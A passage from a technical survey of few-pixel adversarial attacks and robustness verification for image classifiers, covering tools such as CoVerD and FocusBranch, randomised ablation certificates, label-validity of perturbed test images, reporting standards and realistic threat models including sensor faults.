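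CoVerD compares candidate coverings by predicting the mean and spread of their block sizes, without building them. It then generates the blocks of the chosen covering on demand, which saves memory. On average, it ran up to 5.1 times as fast as Calzone, and it can handle changes to six pixels.

Both tools do unnecessary work because they let every pixel in a block change at once. Even if only five pixels may change, a check on a block of 100 pixels also has to cover images in which all 100 change. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen fixed this in 2025 by adding up only the $k$ largest contributions in each block, as in the example with pixels A to D. Other researchers had proposed this sum in 2020 for single-channel inputs between 0 and 1. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen extended it to colour images and other ranges.

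They also worked out the convex hull of the permitted images, which is the smallest shape without dents or gaps that contains them all. Measure each pixel's change as a share $s_i$ of the largest change possible in that direction, taking the largest share among the channels if the pixel is coloured. The hull consists of all images with

$$\sum_i s_i \le k, \qquad 0 \le s_i \le 1.$$

With $k = 5$, the convex hull of the permitted images includes images with five fully changed pixels and images with ten half-changed ones. A linear function has the same minimum over the hull as over the permitted images, so minimizing it over the hull gives an exact bound.

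The upper limit on $s_i$ matters, even though dropping it barely changes the shape's volume when there are many pixels. Without it, the whole budget can go to one pixel, and the bound falls by $k$ times the largest contribution. In the four-pixel example, a budget of two would let pixel B go from 0.8 to −0.8, an impossible brightness. The bound would fall by 1.6 to −0.1, and the proof would fail.

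Small improvements of this kind can determine whether a proof succeeds because they add up over the layers. In Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen's example, a network with three inputs and a budget of two, the tighter method raises the lower bound on one internal value only from −12 to −10.6. At the output, it raises the lower bound from −1 to 0.05, which proves that the output is positive. The new bound made CoVerD 1.24 to 7.07 times as fast on its hardest benchmarks, with a geometric mean of 3.16.

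### FocusBranch

In all these tools, every block must contain all the changed pixels. If a network is hard to bound, only small blocks succeed, so the number of blocks becomes enormous. FocusBranch, which Deng and colleagues released in November 2026, requires only some of the changed pixels to lie in a chosen set.

FocusBranch divides the problem into nodes, each with a focus set $S$ and a level $l$. A node allows at most $k - l$ changed pixels outside $S$. For example, in an eight-pixel image with a budget of $k = 4$, a node with focus set {1, 3, 7, 8} and level 2 allows changes to pixels 1, 3, 5 and 6, because only 5 and 6 are outside the focus set. It doesn't allow changes to 2, 4, 5 and 7, because three of those pixels are outside. To find the worst case for a linear bound, FocusBranch adds the $l$ largest contributions in the focus set to the $k - l$ largest among all the remaining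 pixels.

If the bound fails to prove a node, FocusBranch splits it in one of two ways:

- If the focus set has more than $l$ pixels, it covers the set with smaller ones. The node above splits into {1, 3, 7}, {1, 3, 8} and {3, 7, 8}, all at level 2.
- If the focus set has exactly $l$ pixels, it adds one more pixel and raises the level by one. The set {1, 3} at level 2 splits into six sets at level 3, one for each of the other six pixels.

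Starting at a low level can save much of the work. On an MNIST image with a budget of five, proving the node for one pair of pixels settles all 79 million sets of five that contain the pair, so FocusBranch can skip every larger focus set that includes the pair. Low-level nodes are harder to prove, though, so the tool first tests samples at every level and starts at the one with the shortest predicted time. It uses a mixed-integer solver only when it can't split a node any further, which happened in 7.4% of its successful proofs.

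Deng and colleagues measured success on candidate instances. Each is a correctly classified image, paired with a network and a pixel budget, for which no adversarial example within the budget was already known. They found most of the known adversarial examples by running σ-zero beforehand. The table shows the share of candidate instances that each tool proved robust to changes of up to five pixels, with a limit of 30 minutes per instance.

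| | Fully connected networks | Convolutional networks |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate instances | 421 | 319 |
| CoVerD | 0.2% | 31.0% |
| CoVerD with the 2025 bound | 42.5% | 61.4% |
| FocusBranch | 87.2% | 85.9% |

Some of the unproved candidates may be vulnerable, and no sound verifier could prove those robust. The share of provable cases that FocusBranch proves is therefore at least as high as these figures.

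FocusBranch's gains on convolutional networks depend on checking many nodes together on a graphics processor, which the earlier tools cannot do. When Deng and colleagues turned off all parallel processing, in tests mostly at budgets of five and six, FocusBranch still proved more cases than its closest rival on fully connected networks (292 against 197) but slightly fewer on convolutional ones (140 against 155). Each internal value in a convolutional network often depends on only a few pixels, so even one changed pixel outside the focus set can be among the most damaging. Low-level nodes therefore rarely pass.

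### How closely proofs and attacks agree

The proofs give a lower limit on robust accuracy, and the known adversarial examples give an upper limit. Deng and colleagues used 100 test images for most networks, so their counts for those networks are also percentages. The table gives the range that must contain the true robust accuracy on the images tested.

| Network | 3 pixels | 4 pixels | 5 pixels | 6 pixels |
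|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected, 1,000 neurons | 91% | 81–82% | 47–68% | 13–59% |
| The same network, retrained against few-pixel changes | 89% | 80% | 61–70% | 29–60% |
| MNIST, convolutional, 3,604 neurons | 84% | 74% | 67% | 55–62% |
| Fashion-MNIST, convolutional, 4,504 neurons | 68% | 54–60% | 32–54% | 4–47% |

At three pixels, the lower and upper limits are equal on all four networks, so the robust accuracy is exact. The gap between the limits widens as more pixels are allowed to change, and on the Fashion-MNIST network at six pixels the true robust accuracy could be almost anything below 47%. Retraining raised the number of proofs at five pixels from 47 to 61, but the upper limit rose only from 68 to 70, so its clearest effect was to make the network easier to verify rather than more robust.

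All of these networks are small. Deng and colleagues tested 13, of which 12 had between 384 and 4,852 neurons and the largest had 34,688. They tested the largest on ten MNIST images, allowing changes to at most three pixels and up to an hour per image, and proved eight of the nine candidates robust. The only CIFAR-10 network was also tested on ten images with the same pixel limit, and FocusBranch proved four of the five candidates robust. None of the verifiers discussed here has proved robustness to few-pixel changes for a network like the ResNets in the attack benchmarks.

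A proof also depends on correct software. Deng and colleagues found that auto_LiRPA, a widely available tool for computing linear bounds, certified some images as robust even though they already had adversarial examples for them. The mathematics was sound, but the code for few-pixel changes assumed that every input lies between 0 and 1, and some of the networks used inputs on another scale. Running a strong attack on certified images is an easy way to catch such errors.

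### Randomised ablation

Another way to get a guarantee is to build a classifier that is easy to reason about. Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, hide most of an image's pixels at random, have a network classify what remains, and repeat this many times. The final prediction is the class predicted most often. They train the network on images with pixels hidden in this way, and mark hidden pixels with a special code that distinguishes them from black ones.

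A changed pixel can affect a vote only if it is among the visible ones. Suppose that the image has $d$ pixels, that each vote uses $n$ of them, and that an attacker changes $k$. The chance that a vote includes at least one changed pixel is

$$\Delta = 1 - \binom{d-k}{n} \Big/ \binom{d}{n}.$$

In all other votes the network receives the same input as before, so no class's share of the votes can rise or fall by more than $\Delta$. If the correct class has a share above $0.5 + \Delta$, it keeps its majority whatever the attacker does. For an MNIST image with 45 visible pixels and eight changed ones, $\Delta$ is about 0.38, so the correct class needs more than about 88% of the votes. With 12 changed pixels, $\Delta$ exceeds 0.5 and this rule can't certify any image.

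Showing fewer pixels lowers $\Delta$ but makes the votes less accurate. With 45 visible pixels, the combined classifier was right on about 97% of MNIST images, and the median image had a guarantee against changes to eight pixels. With five visible pixels, accuracy fell to about 32%. On ImageNet, which is far too large a problem for the verifiers above, the median guarantee was 16 pixels. The method scales because proving the guarantee requires counting votes, not analyzing the network's weights.

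This guarantee differs from a verifier's in three ways. First, it applies to the voting classifier and doesn't show that the underlying network is robust when it receives a whole image. Second, it is statistical, because there are too many possible selections of 45 pixels to run them all. Levine and Feizi instead estimate the vote shares from a sample, so each certificate holds with probability at least $1 - \alpha$. If $\alpha$ were 0.1%, we would expect at most about ten of 10,000 certificates to be wrong. Third, the guarantee concerns the result of a vote over every possible selection. In use, the classifier has to estimate that result from another sample, which adds another small chance of error, makes each prediction much slower, and sometimes leaves the vote too close to call.

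## Turning a perturbation into a valid test

A software test needs an input, an expected output and a rule, called the test oracle, for deciding whether the actual output passes. The oracle is simple for an ordinary test image because a person has already labelled the image. Nobody has labelled the altered copies, and a search can produce thousands of them in a minute.

Testers avoid this problem by giving the changed image the same label as the original. If a photograph shows a cat, they assume that it still shows a cat after one pixel changes, and they count any other answer as a failure. All the searches and proofs described so far depend on this assumption. It is hard to doubt for one pixel of a photograph, but it becomes less reliable as the pixel budget grows, and neither a search nor a proof checks whether it still holds.

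### When the label changes too

*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) states the assumption that a perturbation leaves an image's correct label unchanged. Let $\mathcal{O}(x)$ be the label that people would give to an image $x$, with a special value for images that people cannot label. A network $f$ is wrong on an altered image $x'$ if people can label it and $f(x') \neq \mathcal{O}(x')$. No program can compute $\mathcal{O}$, so testers start from a correctly classified image $x$ and check whether $f(x') \neq f(x)$ instead. The two conditions are equivalent only if $\mathcal{O}(x') = \mathcal{O}(x)$.

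| What people see in the altered image | The network keeps its answer | The network changes its answer |
|---|---|---|
| The original class | Pass, correctly | Fail, correctly |
| Another class | Pass, wrongly | Fail, wrongly if the new answer is the class people see |
| No recognisable class | No valid verdict | No valid verdict |

Tramèr and colleagues looked for wrong passes, where the picture's meaning changes but the network's answer doesn't. They studied sparse changes using MNIST digits.

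1. Take a digit, such as an 8, and find the most similar training image of a different digit, allowing small rotations and shifts.
2. Mark the pixels where the two images differ and group them into clusters.
3. Copy different combinations of these clusters onto the original, looking for a small change that turns it into the other digit.

This procedure doesn't use a network, so the same images can test any classifier. Forty people then labelled both altered and ordinary digits. For 55 of the 100 sparsely altered images, at least 70% of the labellers agreed on a new label. The successful changes affected 25.9 pixels on average, about 3% of the image, and one turned a 3 into a 5 by changing 20 pixels. Careless labelling can't explain this, since everyone gave the same label to 98 of 100 unaltered digits. The paper also reports 34 images that kept their label and 18 without agreement. The three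 counts add up to 107 rather than 100, so at least one is wrong, but the results table also gives 55%.

On the images whose label had changed, an ordinary network matched people's labels 80% of the time, compared with only 38% for a network built to resist sparse changes. The resistant network had learned to ignore changes of this size, even when they changed the correct label.

Proofs of robustness have the same weakness. Tramèr and colleagues tested a network certified to have 87% robust accuracy on MNIST under L-infinity changes of up to 0.4. They altered 50 digits by hand within that limit, and the network's labels matched people's for 12% of them. The proof was correct, but it was about whether the network kept the original labels, and people no longer saw those digits in the altered images.

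A test with a pixel budget of $k$ is therefore valid for an image only if no change to $k$ pixels can alter its label. The few-pixel verifiers use budgets of up to six on MNIST, well below the average of 26 in this experiment. This suggests that their tests are valid, but the procedure may have missed smaller changes, and a few dark pixels might be enough to close the top of a 4 and make it a 9. A better measure of size would not remove this doubt. Tramèr and colleagues showed that a measure that always placed images with the same label closer together than images with different labels would be as hard to build as a perfect classifier, because anyone who had it could classify a new image by finding its nearest labelled neighbour.

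### A visible change can still be a fair test

A perturbed image is a valid test if its correct label hasn't changed, even if the perturbation is visible. For example, a bright red pixel on a cat's ear is easy to see, but the picture still shows a cat. Invisibility matters to an attacker who has to get an image past a human reviewer. A tester only needs the label to stay the same, and so should ask human judges what the picture shows rather than whether someone has altered it.

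Most user studies ask the second question. Park, Yeon and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Adversarial Attacks Imperceptible to Humans in Visual Recognition*, showed CIFAR-10 images to 107 people and asked whether each one looked like an adversarial example. One-pixel images passed as unaltered 57.26% of the time, so people flagged the other 42.74%. But they also flagged 11.46% of normal images. If people who miss the pixel still say "altered" at that rate, the share $s$ who really notice it satisfies

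$$s + (1-s) \times 0.1146 = 0.4274,$$

which gives about 35%. These people knew what adversarial examples were and were looking for them, so a casual viewer would probably notice fewer.

In the original study of OPA2D, a one-pixel method that ranks pixels before choosing colours, 81.04% of participants noticed the older one-pixel attack, and only 49% noticed OPA2D's changes, which its developers had designed to be less conspicuous. Morshed and colleagues mistakenly credit OPA2D with the 81% detection rate, which is a weakness of the earlier method. That rate is much higher than Park and colleagues' 43%, which suggests that visibility depends heavily on the images, the colours and how the question is asked.

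Changing more pixels also does not always make a perturbation easier to see. Su and colleagues compared their five-pixel images with one-pixel images and judged that five faint changes could be at least as hard to see as one strong change.

Small changes to an image can also influence people's judgments. In experiments described by Google DeepMind (2024), people saw subtly altered pictures and had to choose, for example, the more cat-like one. They picked the picture altered towards "cat" more than half the time, even though they could still see what the original object was. These changes covered the whole image. Because the experiments used a forced choice, they do not show that people would mislabel such pictures, but they are a reason to ask for a label directly and to set the required level of agreement in advance, as Tramèr and colleagues did.

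### Tools that generate test images

An attack can stop at its first success, but a tester wants to know how many images fail, how they fail, and how much remains unchecked.

*Feature-Guided Black-Box Safety Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (Wicker, Huang and Kwiatkowska, 2018) directs the search towards the parts of a picture likely to matter. Its tool uses SIFT, a standard image-processing method, to find distinctive features such as corners. It then treats the search as a game in which one player chooses a feature and the other chooses which of its pixels to change. A tree search of the kind used in Go programs explores the moves, looking for a small change that causes an error. The tool needs only the network's outputs.

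Ruan, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Global Robustness Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees for L0 Norm*, measure the smallest number of pixels that must change to cause an error, which is the Hamming distance to the nearest error. Their method raises a lower limit on this number by examining sets of one pixel, then two, and so on. It lowers an upper limit by finding changes that cause errors and removing the unnecessary ones. A tester can stop at any time and read off the gap between the two limits. The number of sets grows so quickly that the lower limit cannot rise far.

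Both tools still give the altered image the original image's label. *Black-Box Multi-Robustness Testing for Neural Networks*, a 2025 workshop paper by Downing and Bultan, presents MuL2, a tool that tries to detect when that label may be wrong. MuL2 tests many labelled images together. It adds random changes of a fixed L2 size $r$ to each image, clips pixel values to the valid range, and records a fault if the network's answer changes. If the altered image also lies within $r$ of a labelled image from a different class, MuL2 discards the fault because the correct label is uncertain.

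This rule removed 2% to 4% of the reported faults in tests on two MNIST networks and one CIFAR-10 network. It can catch a problem only where the collection contains two similar images with different labels. Tramèr and colleagues had to rotate and shift training digits to get close to their originals, and the rotated copies are not in the collection, so MuL2's rule could miss such cases. It would help even less with few-pixel tests on photographs, because two five-pixel neighbourhoods overlap only if the photographs differ in ten pixels or fewer, and different photographs almost never do.

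MuL2 also measures the variety of faults by counting the different pairs of correct class and wrong answer among them, out of a possible 90 for ten classes. In two hours on MNIST, the best version of the tool found 10,798 faults on LeNet-1, covering 56 pairs, and 554 on LeNet-5, covering 16. On a network with 98.08% accuracy on Chinese street signs, it made the network mistake one warning sign for a crosswalk sign 390 times. Developers can use that concentration to decide which confusion to fix first.

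The raw fault counts need more careful interpretation because they are totals for a fixed time, and a network that runs faster has more chances to fail in that time. Many faults may also come from a single weakness. Zhao and colleagues found about 40 damaging pixels in each vulnerable CIFAR-10 image. Treating each pixel as a separate failure would count the same image about 40 times, so the image is the natural unit for a success rate.

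### Does neuron coverage show that a test is thorough?

Programmers often judge a set of tests by code coverage, the share of the program's lines that the tests run. A line that no test runs could hide any fault. Neuron coverage carries the idea over to networks. For a set of test images $T$ and a threshold $\tau$, it is

$$\text{coverage}(T) = \frac{\text{neurons whose output exceeds } \tau \text{ on at least one image in } T}{\text{all neurons}}.$$

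The analogy is weak because almost every neuron takes part in every calculation. A network can activate all its neurons on correctly classified pictures and still fail on a particular combination of values.

In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) added a term rewarding more varied activations to existing attacks. The resulting test sets had higher neuron coverage, but they exposed fewer defects, looked less natural and pushed the networks' answers towards particular classes.

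Later work partly defends coverage-driven testing. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, confirmed that coverage-driven methods find fewer defects than gradient-based searches. But retraining a network on the results of gradient-based searches did not repair the defects that coverage-driven methods had found, so the two methods find partly different defects. Yuan, Pang and Wang (2023), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, accept that counting single neurons is a poor measure of the quality of a set of tests, and propose measuring how widely each layer's outputs, taken together, vary across the tests.

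Downing and Bultan's comparison of MuL2 with DeepHunter, a tool guided by neuron coverage, fits the sceptical view but does not settle the dispute. DeepHunter found new kinds of error quickly for about five minutes and then levelled off, while MuL2's random changes kept finding more. MuL2 overtook DeepHunter with a radius of 9.5 but not with 9, so the ranking depended on how large a change the testers allowed.

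Vargas and Su found that successful and failed one-pixel changes altered each layer by similar amounts on average. This is a further reason to doubt measures based on how much activity a test causes, since they would not easily distinguish the two.

### Why test with both L0 and L-infinity

Kotyan and Vargas (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Assessment*, argue that a network needs two separate tests, one with a few strong changes and one with a slight change everywhere. They set four levels for each. The L0 test changes up to 1, 3, 5 or 10 pixels, and the L-infinity test changes every color value by up to 1, 3, 5 or 10 of the 255 brightness steps. Both tests use black-box searches, so they also work on classifiers without usable gradients. The table gives success rates on 100 CIFAR-10 images.

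| | 1 pixel | 10 pixels | 1 step everywhere | 10 steps everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 12% | 85% | 33% | 83% |
| ResNet, adversarially trained | 22% | 86% | 3% | 57% |
| CapsNet | 21% | 57% | 13% | 97% |

Adversarial training against L-infinity changes made the ResNet much harder to break with such changes but did not help against few-pixel ones. CapsNet, which groups its neurons into small vectors, has the best score in the table at ten pixels and the worst at ten steps. A tester who used only one kind of change could therefore rank these networks wrongly for the other.

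Two kinds of change can also have similar success rates but fool the network on different images. On the ordinary ResNet, the two success rates at the highest level differ by only two points, yet about 17% of the images were vulnerable to one kind of change and not to the other.

Kotyan and Vargas leave out L1 and L2 because a limit on the total change does not control how that change is distributed across the image. In their example, an image is unrecognisable although its L2 change is only 356 on the 0-to-255 scale, less than a one-pixel change can reach. They put the one-pixel maximum at 765, but that is the sum of the three channel changes. The L2 maximum is $255\sqrt{3}$, about 442, so the example still holds.

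Their claim that L0 and L-infinity limits guarantee recognisable images is too strong, since Tramèr and colleagues stayed within both kinds of limit while altering digits enough to change their correct labels. The claim is plausible for the low limits they use. However, a network could pass both tests and still fail when 100 pixels change by 50 steps each.

### What a usable report states

A success rate is hard to interpret without knowing which images are counted in its denominator. Kotyan and Vargas also tested a ResNet with a defence called total variance minimisation, which smooths images before classification. The defence was designed for ImageNet and worked badly on CIFAR-10, where the network's ordinary accuracy fell to 47.55%. With three pixels, the search succeeded on 52% of images for the plain ResNet and 12% for the defended one, which makes the defended network look more than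 four times as resistant.

| | Plain ResNet | With the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary accuracy | 92.67% | 47.55% |
| Success rate, 3 pixels | 52% | 12% |
| Robust accuracy, if the rate is a share of correctly classified images | 44.5% | 41.8% |
| Robust accuracy, if the rate is a share of all images | 40.7% | 35.6% |

On either reading, the plain network classifies more images correctly under attack. The attack's success rate on the defended network is low partly because that network had already misclassified more than half of the images before any attack. Kotyan and Vargas's calculation for ten pixels roughly matches the first reading, but readers shouldn't have to work that out. Researchers should state whether images that the network already misclassified were eligible, and report ordinary and robust accuracy beside the success rate. Whether such images were eligible also helps explain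 why the original one-pixel attack had much higher success rates on the Kaggle images than on clean images.

The number of queries matters as much. Park and colleagues limited the one-pixel search to 100 attempts per image and caused the network to misclassify 11.40% of 500 images it had originally classified correctly. If they kept the original population of 400 candidates, the search ended before completing its first random generation, so the result measures random guessing. Torchattacks, a library of attacks, sets its one-pixel attack to 10 candidates and 10 steps by default, or about 100 queries. The original method used 40,000, so two teams that both report "the one-pixel attack" can differ 400-fold in the number of queries.

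A larger pixel budget should never give a lower success rate, because a three-pixel search can make any one-pixel change and leave the other two pixels alone. For the defended ResNet, the measured rate fell from 16% with one pixel to 12% with three. The true three-pixel rate on those images must be at least 16%, so the three-pixel search missed some errors. Listing results for several budgets lets readers check for such drops.

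Repeated runs help to show how much a search misses. If a search finds the damaging pixel of a vulnerable image half the time, three independent runs find it at least once with probability

$$1 - (1 - 0.5)^3 = 87.5\%.$$

A report should say whether its success rate is an average over runs or counts an image as misclassified if any run succeeds. Repeating the test with a different search algorithm is also useful. In Kotyan and Vargas's preliminary test, differential evolution fooled ResNet on 24% of images by changing one pixel, while CMA-ES, another evolutionary method, fooled it on 12%. They used CMA-ES for the main comparison because it did much better on the L-infinity test, so their one-pixel rate for ResNet is probably too low.

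Sampling error comes on top of this. For a rate $p$ measured on $n$ images, an approximate 95% interval is

$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

If a one-pixel attack succeeds on 12% of 100 images, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 6% to 18%. On a different set of images, Kotyan and Vargas found a one-pixel rate of 29% for the same network, well outside that range. The rates for all seven of their undefended networks were higher on the second set, so the images or the settings probably differed systematically. Kotyan and Vargas would call a network "1-pixel-safe" if no attack succeeded, but that result on 100 images is compatible with a true rate of up to 3%.

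A complete result fits in a few lines, as in this invented example: "We drew 1,000 test images at random, and the network classified 920 correctly. We allowed one pixel to take any 8-bit colour and ran five searches of 40,000 queries on each of the 920. For 276 of them (30%, interval 27% to 33%), at least one search caused a misclassification, so robust accuracy is at most 64.4% on this sample." The interval accounts for the random choice of images but not for misclassifications that all five searches missed.

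### How one-pixel studies are reported in practice

The review by Morshed and colleagues shows that published work is far from this standard. They selected 32 one-pixel studies from 2017 to February 2026 and rated 28 of them reproducible, but only two had released complete code. Four used a highly varied set of images, while most relied on small collections such as MNIST and CIFAR-10. They still gave most of the studies 4 or 5 out of 5 for overall quality, which seems generous.

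Morshed and colleagues warn against comparing success rates across studies, and the tables in their review show why. One column headed "attack success rate" includes 30.1%, which is how often a detector located the altered pixel, and another entry gives the number of bits that a one-pixel change can hide in an image. The review also gives differential evolution a success rate of 42% to 71% on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, although Su and colleagues reported 16.04% on ImageNet in the original paper. It is therefore safer to take figures from the primary studies than from the review.

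Their account of how they chose the studies also has an error. Their searches returned 3,929 records, 3,113 of them from Google Scholar, and they say they removed 3,647 as duplicates. The other two databases supplied only 816 records, so even if all of those repeated Google Scholar results, more than 2,800 duplicates would have to come from within Google Scholar. Either they removed some records for another reason, or the count is wrong.

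The review lacks evidence on vision transformers partly because its search terms, "one-pixel attack" and "single-pixel attack", leave out most work on larger pixel budgets, such as the tests of XCiT. Morshed and colleagues call for a shared benchmark that runs different attack searches on the same images and networks under the same rules. If it included convolutional networks and transformers of similar accuracy, it could directly test whether dividing an image into patches weakens the effect of one pixel.

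## Who or what changes a pixel: attackers and sensor faults

A valid one-pixel test shows that a network can make an error. How much the error matters depends on whether anything would change that pixel in practice. An attacker might change it deliberately, or a faulty sensor by accident. Only the attacker looks for the most damaging pixel, so the same test result can imply very different risks in the two cases.

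### What an attacker would need

A one-pixel attacker must be able to edit the digital image after the camera or scanner produces it and before the network reads it. The attacker also needs scores for thousands of candidate images, either from the target network or from a close copy. Korpihalkola, Sipola and colleagues (2020), in *One-Pixel Attack Deceives Computer-Assisted Diagnosis of Cancer*, simulated this with a breast-cancer classifier that returned a score for every image they sent to its web interface.

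The attacker must also have a reason to change so little. Someone who can edit a hospital's images could replace a whole image, or perhaps alter the stored diagnosis. A tiny change helps only if a person will look at the image and might notice a larger change. It does not help against software that checks files for tampering, because changing even one pixel alters a file's cryptographic checksum.

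### The case against tiny changes as a security threat

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) asked which real attackers would have to keep their changes small. They sorted attacks by what the attacker is allowed to submit and looked for a realistic example of each kind.

| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A given image with changes that nobody can detect | None found |
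| A given image with any changes that preserve its content | A pirated boxing match, cropped or re-filmed to get past a copyright filter |
| Anything that doesn't look suspicious | A disguise that fools a face-recognition camera without alarming the guards |
| Anything that carries a particular message or function | Spam, or malware that still works |
| Anything at all | A fake face that unlocks a stolen phone |

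One-pixel changes are often visible, so they belong in the second row, but attackers in that row don't need to limit themselves to one pixel. Someone streaming a pirated boxing match, for example, can crop the picture because viewers will put up with it. Gilmer and colleagues do accept that a limit on the number of changes can be realistic, and they cite earlier work on spam filters that justified one.

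They also examined scenarios that researchers often use to motivate defences against small changes. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over or put a bag over it, which takes no knowledge of machine learning. A driver who wants to avoid traffic cameras can cover the number plate with fake mud. A subtly altered plate would be less useful, because a person may review the photograph after the software misreads it.

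An attacker who only needs the network to misclassify some image can submit unaltered images until it does. Gilmer and colleagues call this the test set attack. If a network misclassifies 10% of ordinary images, the attack takes ten tries on average, while a one-pixel search can take tens of thousands of queries. But it doesn't help an attacker who must change the result for one particular patient.

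Visible changes can cause an error within a few queries, even on a chosen image. Gilmer and colleagues drew a line at a random angle across MNIST digits and submitted them to a network that had withstood many attacks that used small L-infinity changes. The median number of queries before an error was six.

### Replies to the critique

Ian Goodfellow, a co-author of the paper, disagreed with part of its argument. In a separate passage, he argues that the share of possible inputs that cause errors usually matters little for security, and that it matters more whether an attacker can find the errors easily, repeat them, and use them against several networks. The fast gradient sign method, for example, produces only one altered image per original, but that image fools most undefended networks.

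One-pixel errors do less well by this standard. An attacker can repeat a successful one-pixel change as often as they like, but finding it takes many queries. Zhao and colleagues also found that any two of their networks shared only 5% to 8% of their vulnerable pixels.

Carlini and colleagues concede that limits on the size of a change do not match real threats well. They defend such tests by arguing that a network that fails against small changes will almost certainly fail against a more realistic attacker too. This is convincing if the attacker can edit the digital image, since anyone free to make large changes can also make small ones. It is less convincing if the attacker can only put stickers on a road sign, because they may be unable to produce the required pixel change.

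Carlini and colleagues give two motives for measuring robustness besides security. One is to find the worst case in an unpredictable environment. The other is to measure progress towards human abilities, since networks that match people on ordinary images can do far worse on altered ones. The critique by Gilmer and colleagues applies only to the security motive.

Serban, Poll and Visser (2018) make a similar distinction in *Adversarial Examples - A Complete Characterisation of the Phenomenon*. They point out that an attacker gains little by keeping a perturbation small, because a network can't distinguish small perturbations from large ones and often no person is watching. Small perturbations matter for robustness, because sensor wear and similar faults alter the input slightly and should not drastically change the output. They compare this to a car designed for temperatures up to 40 degrees,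 which should not suddenly fail at 41.

Serban and colleagues also stress that safety is a property of the whole system, not of the algorithm alone. If a bank employee checks every loan decision, the algorithm can be sensitive to small changes and still be safe to use. By the same reasoning, a one-pixel error in a medical classifier is less dangerous if a doctor examines the same image.

### One pixel on a real traffic sign

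A one-pixel attack that works on a physical object would be the best reply to the critics, because the attacker would not need access to the digital image. Morshed and colleagues report a 25% success rate at viewing angles from 0 to 45 degrees in an experiment on traffic signs, which they attribute to Liu and colleagues. They also report that lighting and other distortions lowered the classifier's confidence by 9.2% to 10.9%.

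This is weak evidence. The review gives one success rate for the whole range of angles, so it does not show how quickly success falls as the camera moves to the side, and it omits the number of signs tested. The experiment is also hard to trace because the review gives it the same reference number as a measure of image quality.

Geometry makes a physical one-pixel change difficult. If a sign 60 centimetres wide fills a 32-pixel image, one pixel corresponds to a square of about 1.9 centimetres. A sticker of that size will rarely line up with the camera's pixel grid and will usually spread over four pixels. With a random alignment, the most affected pixel receives on average only

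$$0.75 \times 0.75 \approx 56\%$$

of the intended colour change. The alignment also shifts as a car approaches, so the sticker may affect different pixels from one frame to the next. A larger sticker avoids these problems, but it is no longer a one-pixel attack.

Later work has not closed this gap. Morshed and colleagues found that most one-pixel studies still only simulate their attacks.

### How a fault reaches the network

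A pixel can change without an attacker. Ćiprijanović, Perdue and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness of deep learning algorithms in astronomy*, list several ways a telescope image could end up with one wrong pixel. The light detector may have a defect, the electronics may misread it, a cosmic ray may strike it, or software may corrupt a value while compressing or decompressing the image.

A wrong pixel value can affect the network's answer only if the error is still present after the image has been processed for input. Suppose a camera takes photographs of 4,000 by 3,000 pixels and software shrinks them to 224 by 224 by averaging. Each pixel that the network receives is the average of about 239 camera pixels. If one camera pixel is stuck at white when it should be black, the average rises by 1/239 of the full range, or about one of the 255 brightness steps. A change that small is very unlikely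 to alter the answer on its own. If the software instead keeps one camera pixel in every 239 and discards the rest, it usually discards the faulty pixel, but when it keeps that pixel, the network receives the full error.

Single-pixel faults are therefore most relevant where networks process images at full resolution, as they may with small cut-outs from telescope images or microscope slides. Even there, many faults affect more than one pixel. A cosmic ray can leave a track across several pixels, and JPEG compression works on blocks of 8 by 8, so one corrupted number can alter 64 pixels. Searching for changes to a few pixels or a patch would represent those faults better. Astronomers often combine several exposures and discard values that appear in only one, which removes many cosmic-ray hits before a network processes the image.

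Faults that do affect a single pixel are often mild. Flipping one random bit of an 8-bit colour value changes one channel by 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 or 128 steps, so half of the possible flips change it by eight steps or fewer. The original one-pixel attack on CIFAR-10 changed every channel by an average of 123 to 145 steps.

### Galaxy images

Ćiprijanović, Kafkes and colleagues (2021), in *DeepAdversaries*, used a one-pixel search as a stand-in for these faults. They trained two networks, ConvNet and ResNet18, to classify simulated galaxies as spiral, elliptical or merging. ConvNet is a small network with three convolutional layers, and ResNet18 has about nine times as many weights. The images measured 100 by 100 pixels and imitated ten years of observations by the Rubin Observatory, a survey telescope in Chile. A second, noisier set imitated one year.

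They also tried domain adaptation, which trains a network to work on two kinds of data at once. The network learned from labelled ten-year images and also received one-year images without labels. The training loss was

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{classification}} + 0.05\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{mismatch}},$$

where the second term measures how differently the two sets are distributed in the network's latent space. This is the list of 256 numbers by which the network represents an image just before the final classification. A low mismatch means that the network relies on features that both sets share.

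| ResNet18 | Ordinary training | Domain adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, ten-year images | 72% | 82% |
| Accuracy, one-year images | 43% | 66% |
| Mean latent distance from an image to its one-pixel version | 16.8 | 38.1 |
| Mean latent distance from an image to its noisier version | 20.2 | 29.7 |

Domain adaptation clearly helped with noise, but the evidence on single pixels is weaker. The search changed ResNet18's answer on 136 of 150 images both with and without domain adaptation. Ćiprijanović and colleagues argue that the network still became more robust, because the altered images had to move about 2.3 times as far in latent space before the answer changed. On ConvNet they moved about 1.3 times as far. The search also needed more generations, although the paper doesn't give the number.

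A longer distance in latent space does not necessarily mean more robustness. If training doubled all 256 numbers and halved the weights that the final layer applies to them, every distance would double but the network's answers would stay the same. Similar rescaling may explain part of the increase, since the distance to the noisier images also grew, by a factor of about 1.5.

The 136 successes probably include images that the network had already misclassified. ResNet18 would correctly classify about 123 of 150 randomly chosen images at 82% accuracy, and about 108 at 72%.

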